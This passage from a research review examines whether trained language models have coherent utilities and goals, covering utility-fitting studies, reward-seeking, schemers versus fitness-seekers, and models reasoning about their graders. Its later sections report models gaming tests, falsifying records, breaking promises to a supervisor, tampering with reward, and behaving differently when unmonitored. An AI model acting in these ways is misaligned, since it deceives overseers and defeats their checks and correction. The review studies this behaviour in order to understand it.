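The source of the consistency is also unclear. As models get larger, their utilities become more alike, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because their training texts overlap. A network that had learned how people usually rank outcomes could reproduce a consistent ranking when prompted. The ranking would then be a real regularity in the model's answers, but it might be only knowledge about people, with little influence on the model's other behaviour.

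### Gambles and the four axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models directly on the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. They scored models by the proportion of decisions that satisfied the axioms. Models scored consistently higher when they wrote out reasoning before answering. Without this, models often failed even basic requirements, so Tak and colleagues estimated utilities only for models that reasoned.

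They looked most closely at Qwen3-4B, a small open model. When it reasoned and the prompt gave no special instructions, it chose gambles almost exactly by their expected value in dollars. An agent that chooses this way takes a 10 per cent chance of $100 over a certain $5, because the gamble is worth $10 on average. The model also showed little sign of loss aversion, the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

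It also departed from expected utility by strongly favouring a bet with a known 50 per cent chance over one with unknown odds. An expected utility maximiser with no reason to think the unknown odds were worse would be indifferent.

The fitted utility function also changed with the prompt. Tak and colleagues modelled the utility of x dollars as x raised to a power ρ. Without an emotional prompt, ρ was close to 1, so doubling the money roughly doubled its utility. When a prompt told the model to simulate fear, ρ fell below 1 and the model almost never gambled. If ρ were 0.5, the 10% chance of $100 would have an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the certain $5 would have a utility of 2.24, so the agent would take the $5.

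Inducing emotions lowered compliance with the axioms only modestly. A model can therefore make fairly consistent choices under each prompt and still have different utilities under different prompts. This makes it hard to attribute one utility function to the whole network, unless the prompt is one of the function's inputs. When the options are sums of money, expected value is also the textbook answer. A model that calculates it correctly may be solving an arithmetic problem, in which case its choices are little evidence of whether it would act to obtain money.

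### Improving an outcome step by step

A utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes should also help predict a model's choices when those outcomes change. If a model prefers A to B, and A+ is a better version of A, it should normally prefer A+ to B as well. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested this in *Incoherent Values?* (2026), using outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues. They turned each outcome into a "ladder" of seven statements, with the original in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. Only one valued feature changed along each ladder. For instance, a step could replace a poor generator with an excellent one, but could not replace one generator with five.

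A language model wrote the ladders, and people checked them and marked 35 for revision. Another model, GPT-5.5, then compared the steps, looked for ambiguous improvements and tried to put the shuffled steps back in order. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed. Ajayi and colleagues compared every step in these ladders with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times each, swapping the order of the options half the time. Each pairing of a ladder with an outside statement gave a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model.

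They give this example of a curve that passes:

0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90.

If the fifth number were 0.48 instead of 0.65, the curve would fail, because the model would choose the fifth version less often than the slightly worse fourth version. A curve fails if it has even one such reversal. The share of curves with no reversal averaged 59.5 per cent across 16 model configurations and ranged from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent.

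Reasoning before answering generally helped, as the percentages of curves without a reversal show:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized Mini chose more consistently than the full model with or without reasoning. This appears to conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that consistency rises with scale. But developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, so a comparison within one recent family is weak evidence about the effect of size alone. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may itself make a small model's choices more consistent.

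### Whether the ladder test is too strict

The failing curve in the example rises from 0.10 to 0.90 and dips by only 0.02. To allow for small dips, Ajayi and colleagues also measured how closely each curve matches the nearest curve that never reverses direction, where 1 is a perfect match. In the example, the nearest curve replaces 0.50 and 0.48 with two values of 0.49, and the match is 0.9996. The average match across all models was 0.932.

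Most reversals do not seem to be trivial. A curve without a reversal matches perfectly and scores 1, so the remaining 40.5 per cent must average about 0.83 for the overall average to be 0.932. For comparison, a curve of 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, in which the model's choice flips completely at one step, scores 0.71. The typical reversal therefore seems to be smaller than a complete flip but much larger than the dip in the earlier example.

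The lowest result, with only 10.1 per cent of curves passing, is an exception. It came from the base version of GLM-4.5, a model trained only to predict text, for which Ajayi and colleagues used the model's probabilities instead of counting its answers. Exact ties are much rarer with probabilities than with counts out of 20, so tiny dips are more likely to make a curve fail. The model's average match was still 0.964. The average pass rate for the other 15 configurations is 62.8 per cent.

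Unclear ladders are unlikely to explain most of the failures. When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to compare two steps of the same ladder, the models chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. A model that recognises the fifth version as better than the fourth may still choose the fifth less often than the fourth when each is compared with a statement from outside the ladder.

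Not every reversal is a cycle, however. If the win rate falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the model still prefers both versions to the outside statement. The Thurstonian model also allows such a fall. Suppose B has a mean of 0, A has a mean of 1, and both have a variance of 0.5, so A's win rate against B is 0.84. If A+ has a higher mean of 1.2 but a variance of 2, its win rate against B is only 0.78. A stricter test for circular preferences would count only reversals that move the win rate across 0.5.

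In another respect, the test is lenient, because it requires only that the win rate never falls. A model that rejected all seven versions of an outcome would have a win rate of zero for each and pass. This may be why Opus 4.6, with reasoning, had the highest share of curves without a reversal. It also had the lowest share with a statistically reliable upward trend, at 58.0 per cent against an average of 77.2, and its average curve was nearly flat. A flat curve could be reasonable if most of the outside statements were much better or much worse than those on the ladder, but it gives less evidence that the model responds to improvements.

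Ajayi and colleagues also tested whether the position of a step predicts choices. For each ladder, they fitted a simple formula to 80 per cent of the combinations of step and outside statement and used it to predict the rest. The predictions averaged 91.8 per cent, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. When they shuffled the labels of the steps, the average fell to 66.4 per cent, which reflects only how hard each outside statement is to beat. A utility function that rises along each ladder therefore predicts many new choices, but it often gets the order of neighbouring steps wrong.

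Failures were more common on some subjects than others. For models without reasoning, 68 per cent of curves about life and species had no reversal, compared with 38 per cent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that subjects differ because models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but a few awkwardly worded ladders could produce the same differences, since there were only four about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion, where models also did poorly.

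### Whether a preferred outcome works as an incentive

To guide behaviour, a utility function has to affect what the model does in tasks other than ranking outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence that it does. They asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and compared the answers with the fitted utilities. The largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. A simple linear formula could also recover the utilities from the networks' internal activity, more accurately in larger models.

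Neither result settles whether a utility function guides what models do. Naming a painting is still a stated choice, and knowing which paintings people admire would help a model answer both kinds of question. The internal evidence shows that a network contains information about the ranking, but networks also contain information they don't use for a given task.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a more demanding test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utility functions to seven models' choices in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and adopting different policies. These functions predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model in every area.

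They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes, and each judge saw the pair in both orders.

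If a model were maximising the fitted utility, believed the offer and could improve its entry without a trade-off, it should have written better entries for outcomes it ranked highly. Excluding ties, the entries written for preferred outcomes won only 51.2 per cent of the 8,400 comparisons. No combination of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

Zhou and Ackerman checked that the judges could detect differences in quality by varying other parts of the prompt:

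| Difference between the two prompts | Wins for the first version (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2 | 48.7 to 53.6 |
| Direct request for effort or no such request | 76.8 | 71.8 to 81.8 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2 | 57.1 to 65.7 |
| Harmful cause or no stated cause | 40.5 | 35.7 to 45.3 |

The models wrote entries that the judges liked better when asked for effort, so they were capable of better work. Larger differences in utility did not improve the entries. Even with the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives, the models did no better than in a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays also made no difference.

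However, the request for effort also tells the model what kind of response to produce, so it isn't simply a stronger incentive than the promised outcomes. The models' incident reports, for example, grew by about 66 words and contained more concrete actions when effort was requested. Models train extensively on following instructions, but probably have little training in writing better when promised a distant good outcome. The experiment therefore shows that the fitted utilities did not work as incentives in these tasks, but it doesn't rule out a motive that operates in other ways.

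The models may still have preferences or goals despite this result. They may not have treated the sponsor's promise as real, or connected the quality of their writing with the chance of winning. A goal might also affect which actions an agent takes without affecting how well it writes an essay. The interval is consistent with a small effect, and Zhou and Ackerman did not test the newest frontier models because of the cost.

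Even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals, entries for harmful causes lost to entries with no stated cause. So a promised consequence can affect a model's work, at least when developers have probably trained the model to oppose that kind of consequence. But the harmful causes did not come from each model's fitted ranking, so this result can't show that the ranking produced the difference.

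Zhou and Ackerman also describe a related paper by Katarina Slama and colleagues, *When do LLM preferences predict downstream behavior?* (2026), which found a closer connection between preferences and behaviour. Models gave advice about donations that matched their preferences, and their refusals followed a similar pattern, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advising someone where to donate is fairly similar to choosing between two outcomes on a questionnaire, so the same ranking could easily affect both, but working harder for a reward is a much less similar task.

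Preferences fitted to a language model's answers can fail to predict what it does in a new task, even when that task is also a choice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses preferences fitted only to questionnaire answers to predict what models will do in the final round of a game. That round has no later moves to consider, so a failure to plan ahead can't explain a wrong prediction. The predicted outcomes still differed from the actual ones, most consistently in how much money the model itself received. The differences for the partner's money and for the environment depended on the game and the model.

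In *Utility Engineering*, the utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model might deny this preference if asked directly. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their preferences had reversed. This resembles Omohundro's prediction that an agent will protect its goals, but Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show present models actively resisting such changes. Zhou and Ackerman tested the kind of ranking that produced the trade between nationalities and found no sign that it motivated the models. This kind of ranking could still do harm if someone asked a model to allocate medical aid, because the task would consist of such choices.

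### Erratic errors and consistent goals

Even if a utility function did guide a model, the model might pursue it erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models make the same mistake each time or fail differently on each attempt. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the target, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. The paper calls the proportion of error that comes from variance "incoherence", or "error-incoherence" in its revised version. This differs from the consistency among choices that allows one utility function to represent them.

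When a model's program scores 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing it, the target is 1. If the model passes on half of its attempts, its average score is 0.5, so the squared bias is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. Every score is also 0.5 away from the average, so the variance is 0.5² = 0.25. The total error is 0.5, and half of it comes from variance.

| Results over many attempts | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | "Incoherence" |
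|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, always fails | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One test, passes half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One test, passes nine times in ten | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Two tests, always passes one and fails the other | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

With a single test, the measure equals the pass rate, so a model that improves from 50 to 90 per cent becomes more "incoherent". The two can differ with more than one test. In the last row, the model passes half of its tests overall but always fails the same one, so none of its error comes from variance.

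Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all recent models in summer 2025. The tests covered science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts still had more variance, although their accuracy was similar.

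Model size had a less consistent effect. Among the Qwen3 models compared, which had up to 32 billion weights, the larger ones made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, variance accounted for a smaller share of the larger models' errors. On the hardest questions, that share stayed about the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. The researchers infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, which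 leads to a meltdown.

Critics object that a system can answer hard questions erratically and still have a consistent goal. A chess player who tries to win every game may blunder differently each time in a difficult position. Consistent answers don't show that a system has a goal either, since a broken program that always answers "C" has no variance in its answers and isn't pursuing anything.

Variation can even be part of a good strategy. The best way to play rock, paper, scissors against a skilled opponent is to choose at random, so an expert who wants only to win will play differently from game to game. Critics also point out that the measure is the proportion of error that comes from variance, which can be high when there is very little error. If the variance is 0.001 and the squared bias is a thousandth of that, nearly all the error comes from variance, but the system could still be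 extremely effective at its task.

The comparison of long and short attempts also has a weakness. On some questions, a short argument may support only one or two plausible answers, while a long one can lead to several. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model.

A reasonable reply to the main objection is that a capable system with a wrong goal should often fail in the same way, as Langosco and colleagues' agent did when it ran past the coin to the end of the level. If models failed differently every time, that would be some evidence against that kind of wrong goal. But the evidence comes mostly from questions with known answers, where a mistake usually reflects a lack of knowledge or skill. It is much less informative about what a model would do when it could achieve several different results.

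Running the same model several times and averaging the results also reduces variance. In the example with one test and a pass rate of one half, averaging four independent attempts cuts the variance from 0.25 to 0.0625 and leaves the squared bias at 0.25, so the "incoherence" falls from 0.5 to 0.2 even though the network is the same. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical when actions can't be undone, but other ways of correcting errors may have a similar effect. An agent that checks its work and tries again could reach the same result reliably, even if its individual attempts were erratic.

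Hägele and colleagues also limit their conclusion to cases where the training objective is close to what the designers intended, as they believe it was for their tasks. Where the objective is wrong, they expect more capable models to show less variance and depart less from that objective, so most of the remaining error would come from consistently doing what training rewarded.

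## Whether trained systems come to pursue reward itself

A system that consistently does what training rewarded may be a reward-seeker, which chooses actions because it expects them to bring high reward, or it may have some other motive that led to the same actions. If training reliably produced reward-seekers, we could learn a system's goal by reading its reward function.

That goal would still differ from the developers' goal. Developers who reward a coding agent for passing tests want working code, while a reward-seeker wants the score. If a test contains a mistake, the reward-seeker will write incorrect code to pass it. It will also change its behaviour once it believes that something else earns reward.

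### Different motives, same behaviour in training

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model to predict which motives training will produce. They treat a network as containing "cognitive patterns", parts of its computation that favour some actions over others. They ask which patterns lead to actions that cause training to strengthen those patterns.

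When a coding agent is being trained, a pattern influences the code that the agent writes, and the reward depends on whether that code passes the tests. The reward then determines how training changes the weights, so patterns that led to passing code gain influence. When the developers deploy the agent, the patterns with the most influence will drive its behaviour.

Mallen describes three families of motives that would do about equally well in this process:

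- Fitness-seekers want reward itself, or something closely connected with it, such as being the system that developers deploy.
- Schemers have a long-term goal, such as gaining power, and perform well in training so that they can pursue it after deployment.
- Kludges are patchworks of narrower motives that work in training, such as copying the expected answers into a program or flattering the user.

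All three would write the code that earns the most reward, so developers can't tell them apart by watching the agent in training. They could behave very differently after deployment. A schemer might disable the systems that monitor it, while an agent with a habit of copying expected answers would probably have no reason to.

A simplified calculation shows what determines which motive prevails. Suppose a network starts with a strong motive to write what the user needs and weak versions of the other three. Some faulty tests reward shortcuts, so the helpful motive earns an average reward of 0.9, while the others earn 1. In each round, training multiplies each motive's influence by e raised to the power of its reward, and we rescale the results to add up to 100 per cent.

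| Motive | Reward per round | Influence at the start (%) | After 50 rounds (%) | After 100 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write what the user needs | 0.9 | 97 | 17.9 | 0.1 |
| Seek reward | 1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 16.6 |
| Scheme | 1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 16.6 |
| Patchwork | 1 | 2 | 54.7 | 66.6 |

Training nearly eliminates the helpful motive. The patchwork remains four times as influential as either of the two motives that earn the same reward, because equal rewards can't change the ratio between them. Real networks don't contain separate motives with known shares, but whenever several motives earn the same reward, something other than reward must determine which one prevails.

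Mallen calls these other influences "implicit priors" in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026). One is simplicity. A single goal that applies everywhere may gain more reinforcement than a rule that helps with only one kind of test, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers over patchworks. A schemer also needs reasoning that connects its long-term goal with doing well in training and would lead it to stop seeking reward if a better strategy appeared. This extra reasoning may fade if training never uses it, leaving a fitness-seeker.

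We can't tell from these arguments how strong the priors are. A network may also learn narrow habits first and earn so much reward from them that a more general motive never develops. What the network learned before reinforcement learning matters too, since a language model may already have a concept of reward or a strong tendency to be helpful.

Developers can also change which motives earn the most reward. In one method, inoculation prompting, they tell a model during training that it may use a shortcut, so taking the shortcut no longer conflicts with following instructions. In the calculation, this could raise the helpful motive's reward to 1, and that motive would keep its 97 per cent share.

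Mallen has since acknowledged that the selection model leaves out how systems might change their own motives by reflecting on them, and he thinks such reflection could be the main influence on those motives. He also expects something like cultural evolution to shape AI motives once systems can stay coherent for long enough, much as culture explains many human motives that natural selection does not.

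### Reward, return and influence

*Fitness-Seekers* argues that if reward-seekers are plausible, several similar systems are plausible too. One might seek the reward for a whole episode, while another seeks the return that follows its current action. When developers give a single reward at the end, as they usually do with language models, both goals lead to the same actions. The goals can lead to different actions when developers reward different actions in an episode by different standards.

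A third possibility is an influence-seeker, which tries to get developers to select and deploy it, even if this means giving up reward. Quirks of the training algorithm could favour it. Some algorithms limit how much one update can change the probability of an action, often to about 20 per cent. Suppose that without the limit, the probability of a safe action would certainly rise by 20 per cent, while that of a gamble would have a one in ten chance of rising by 300 per cent and would otherwise stay the same.

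| | Average gain without the limit | Average gain with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 20% | 20% |
| Gamble | 30% | 2% |

A return-seeker would take the gamble, while an influence-seeker would take the safe action and gain more influence. Mallen notes that training might instead produce a system that still seeks return but gives little weight to very large returns.

Developers might identify a reward-seeker with an "honest test". They would put the system in an isolated environment, truthfully offer it control over its own reward, and see what it does. A system that cares only about current reward should set the reward to the maximum, even if it knows that developers will then try to remove its reward-seeking. An influence-seeker or a schemer should decline, because accepting would put its future at risk.

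However, a reward-seeker might also decline if it didn't believe the offer. If developers trained it to pass the test, it might learn to distrust such offers, or training might replace it with an influence-seeker. Redwood Research therefore considers reward-seekers easier to notice than influence-seekers, but warns that removing the systems developers notice could leave more dangerous ones behind.

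Mallen presents these as idealised cases and expects real systems to have mixed motives. Even so, the distinctions make it harder to infer a system's goal from its training objective. Developers who knew they had a fitness-seeker, and knew its exact reward function, might still not know whether it would give up reward to stay deployed.

### Gaming a specification and optimising reward

Language models often cheat on programming tasks, and many people took this as evidence against Turner's 2022 argument that reward strengthens behaviour without becoming a system's main goal. In a follow-up essay, Turner replied that people use "reward hacking" to mean two different things.

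In specification gaming, a system scores well through an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting its reward function to always return the largest possible number. Turner says that researchers have observed almost only specification gaming, which his original argument did not rule out.

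A commenter on the forum version, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, doubted that anyone expects an AI to care about literal reward, comparing this to people wanting to spend their days copying their own DNA in test tubes. The commenter then recalled that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* relied quite heavily on the idea of true reward optimisers.

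A model could write "to get higher reward, I should do X" for several reasons, so the statement alone doesn't show that it pursues reward itself. Turner points out that the model could be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI systems. It could also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

Turner has withdrawn one part of his earlier case, the argument that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it began early in reinforcement learning, when the system would not yet know what reward was. Language models learn about reward from their training text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because a model may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs always pursue reward and may apply it to itself.

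He still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. His first forecast would fail if a credible published result showed a system that met three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time, across diverse tasks.
- The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so.
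- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

Second, he forecasts that even if such a system appears, nobody will show that the result holds without the influence of stereotypes about AI. Researchers could refute this by replicating the result in a model trained without any text about AI, by removing the stereotypes with a reliable method, or by tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

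The third condition makes the first forecast easier to judge, but much narrower than the question of whether systems pursue reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* did not include this condition in its definition of a reward optimiser. If a system chose every action for the reward it expected but never tried to influence the reward signal, the forecast would come true even though the system was a reward-seeker.

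Turner's main evidence is a 2024 Anthropic study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which a model altered its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is some evidence against the model having a strong tendency to tamper with its reward, but developers have since trained far more capable models. The study also doesn't show whether the model sought reward in ways that didn't involve tampering.

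### Models that reason about their graders

More recent studies have looked at whether systems try to work out how they will be judged. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, at several stages of training. They looked for reasoning about grading or oversight that went beyond the scenario in the prompt, such as speculation about hidden tests. This kind of reasoning became more common as OpenAI trained the model's capabilities, before any safety training. In one test, it increased even though the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

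OpenAI's later safety training had mixed effects. In a test where the model could falsify records, the share of attempts with reasoning about the grader fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have acquired better motives, or stopped writing that reasoning down. In a test with an impossible programming task, the share of attempts with such reasoning fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent.

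A model's written reasoning can't show what it would have done if it had believed something else about the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. One copy's documents stated that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and the other copy's documents stated the reverse. If the model follows the grader, each copy should write in the style it believes the grader prefers.

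The documents had to say that the grader and someone else wanted different things, because models otherwise assumed that everyone agreed. For instance, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, it concluded that the leadership must want that style too.

In repeated tests at four stages of o3's capabilities training, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Its choices between the other three changed much less.

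Another test made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model needed a tool to complete the task, but could get access to it only by promising a supervisor not to use it. The documents attributed one preference to the grader and the opposite one to OpenAI's leadership. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. The last column gives log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the measure the researchers used to compare changes in coding style.

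| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task (%) | Grader rewards honesty (%) | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 4.2 |

Without the documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. Believing that honesty was rewarded made it behave much better, even though the same documents claimed that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite.

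Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. On a set of short tasks, learning to cheat increased the effect of beliefs about the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned the ways these models cheated, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than particular ways to cheat.

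These results are hard to explain by fixed habits alone, since a habit of breaking promises would not change so much with the grader's supposed preferences. They also count against the idea that the models only wanted to do what users or developers asked. But Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking broadly enough to include both wanting approval for its own sake and wanting it to protect another goal, and their method can't separate these motives.

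The method has other weaknesses. The fine-tuning might have changed more than the model's beliefs, and the evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. When the researchers trained a model to please users, it still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They think this training was too weak, though the documents may also have favoured the grader. A constant bias towards the grader would not explain why the effect grew during o3's training.

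### Whether the motive is reward, a further goal or a habit

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports a simpler test of o3. The prompt contains an instruction to give one kind of number, odd or even, and a hint that the other kind will earn reward. The late version followed the hint more often than either the early version or the o3 that OpenAI released. It even decoded hints written in a very obscure programming language. When the prompt included a warning that people would review its reasoning if it followed the hint, it sometimes followed it anyway, often after concluding that the warning was a bluff.

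One commenter argued that this pointed to a reward-seeker, because a schemer or an influence-seeker would have hidden such behaviour. The post's author replied that "we can't tell what it is". The model had not yet had any safety training, so it had little reason to expect bad consequences for itself from following the hint. A schemer might also guess that developers would not retrain it for such minor misbehaviour. And if seeking reward had served a long-term goal well enough, it might have become a habit that no longer required the model to think about the goal.

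The forum post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* gives more weight to habits. It distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit" and argues that much of the bad behaviour people see in everyday use is reflexive. For example, if a user tells a Claude model that they dislike work that only looks successful, the model may readily agree and then produce more such work. A model that was trying to please the user, or even to fool them, should change its approach.

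Schoen replied by citing the experiments with invented documents as evidence that models adapt to what they think graders want. The post's author already accepted that they do, but maintained that it depends on context. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something models do in particular kinds of situation. A model might therefore pursue reward flexibly in tasks that resemble its training and act from habit elsewhere, in which case neither description would fit all of its behaviour.

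Signs that a model is aware of a grader can also appear only in its internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected such signs in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This result fits both a model that pursues reward for its own sake and one that pursues it as a means to something else.

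Behaviour aimed at the scoring can be just as ambiguous. Højmark and colleagues also cite a June 2026 finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. The model may have been pursuing a high score for its own sake, pursuing it for some further purpose or following a habit from training.

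*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) studies how training affects a model that already has a motive to scheme. The researchers gave a model traits associated with scheming, and it then complied with instructions less often when it believed nobody was monitoring it. Further training rewarded compliance but not scheming. The difference between the model's monitored and unmonitored behaviour grew, and it reasoned about oversight more often when it was supervised.

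The behavioural selection model predicts this, because a system that complies to avoid being shut down receives the same reward as one that complies because it accepts the rules. Training strengthened both the compliance and the reasoning behind it. But the researchers supplied the traits, so we can't infer from the experiment how often ordinary training would produce them.

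## When it is justified to say that a trained system has a goal

Seeking reward, scheming and habit can all produce the same behaviour in training, so we often can't tell from behaviour alone which goal a system has. A further problem is that any behaviour fits some utility function, even behaviour that nobody would describe as pursuing a goal.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Any agent can be written as a maximiser of expected utility. Its utility function can assign 1 to every history that its policy could produce and 0 to every other history. The policy is then certain to get a utility of 1, and no other policy can do better. Dewey (2011) used a construction of this kind in *Learning what to value*. Grace gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, whose utility function could return 1 for whatever the creature actually does.

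We would need to know what the creature does in every situation before we could write this function down, so the function can't predict anything. It is even less informative about an agent that acts at random. If an agent turns right 90 per cent of the time and left 10 per cent, both turns get a utility of 1 because it sometimes makes each of them. Always turning left would therefore score just as well as the agent's actual policy.

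The researcher Rohin Shah used this point to argue that coherent agents need not pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his reasoning: all behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all of it is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. The comment accepts this logic but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

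One such connection appears if we restrict what the utility function can depend on. *A simple toy coherence theorem* assigns value only to the final state. Some behaviour then fits no such utility function, just as no utility function over rooms alone fitted the novelty-seeking agent that first chose room A and later room B.

Developers often train systems by grading results, which is a good reason to expect some systems to have goals about outcomes. The fact that a utility function fits a system's behaviour gives no additional reason to expect this.

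Inferring a reward from behaviour runs into the same difficulty. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) describes the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes a constant reward, which, as Martin notes in a university lecture on the subject, explains any policy. If every state gives a reward of 5 and the discount factor is 0.9, every policy has a return of 50, so every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which a single departure from the observed policy would substantially reduce the return. That is a sensible rule, but the observer has to supply it because it can't be inferred from the behaviour.

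The inference also assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Without that assumption, an agent that keeps turning right could want to go right, or it could want to go left and be consistently wrong about how to do it.

To justify saying that a system has a goal, we therefore need more evidence than that its behaviour fits the goal. That evidence might be how well the goal predicts behaviour, the system's training history, its internal workings, or what it does when circumstances change. Each kind of evidence leads to different conclusions about an image classifier, an agent that plays a game for reward, and an explorer driven by novelty.

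### Prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this way of treating a system the intentional stance. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

The calculation starts with a proposed utility function U. For each level of success an agent could have at raising U, it finds the most random policy that achieves that level, so as to assume as little as possible beyond the goal. In a single choice, such a policy takes action a with probability proportional to e^(βU(a)), where β measures how competently the agent pursues the goal. The score is the average log probability of the agent's actual choices under whichever of these policies predicts them best, minus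 their log probability under random guessing.

Suppose an agent at a junction turns right 90 per cent of the time, and we propose that its goal is to go right, with U = 1 for right and 0 for left. The predicted probability of a right turn is e^β/(e^β + 1). The best prediction has β = ln 9, or about 2.2, which makes this probability 0.9. The average log probability is then

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.33,

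while a random guess gets ln 0.5 = −0.69. The goal improves on the guess by about 0.37 nats. MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese 80 per cent of the time, which scores 0.19. A mouse that always went towards it would score 0.69, the most possible in a two-way choice.

Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. β can also be negative, so the goal "left" also scores 0.37 for the agent that usually turns right. The score shows that an agent steers by some quantity, and the sign of β shows whether the agent steers towards or away from that quantity.

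MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in Cliff World, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while a wind sometimes blows it an extra square upwards. They took a policy that was optimal for the grid's reward and made it act at random between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. As the share of random actions rose, the score for the grid's reward fell towards zero, as did the score for the best utility function that a small neural network could find.

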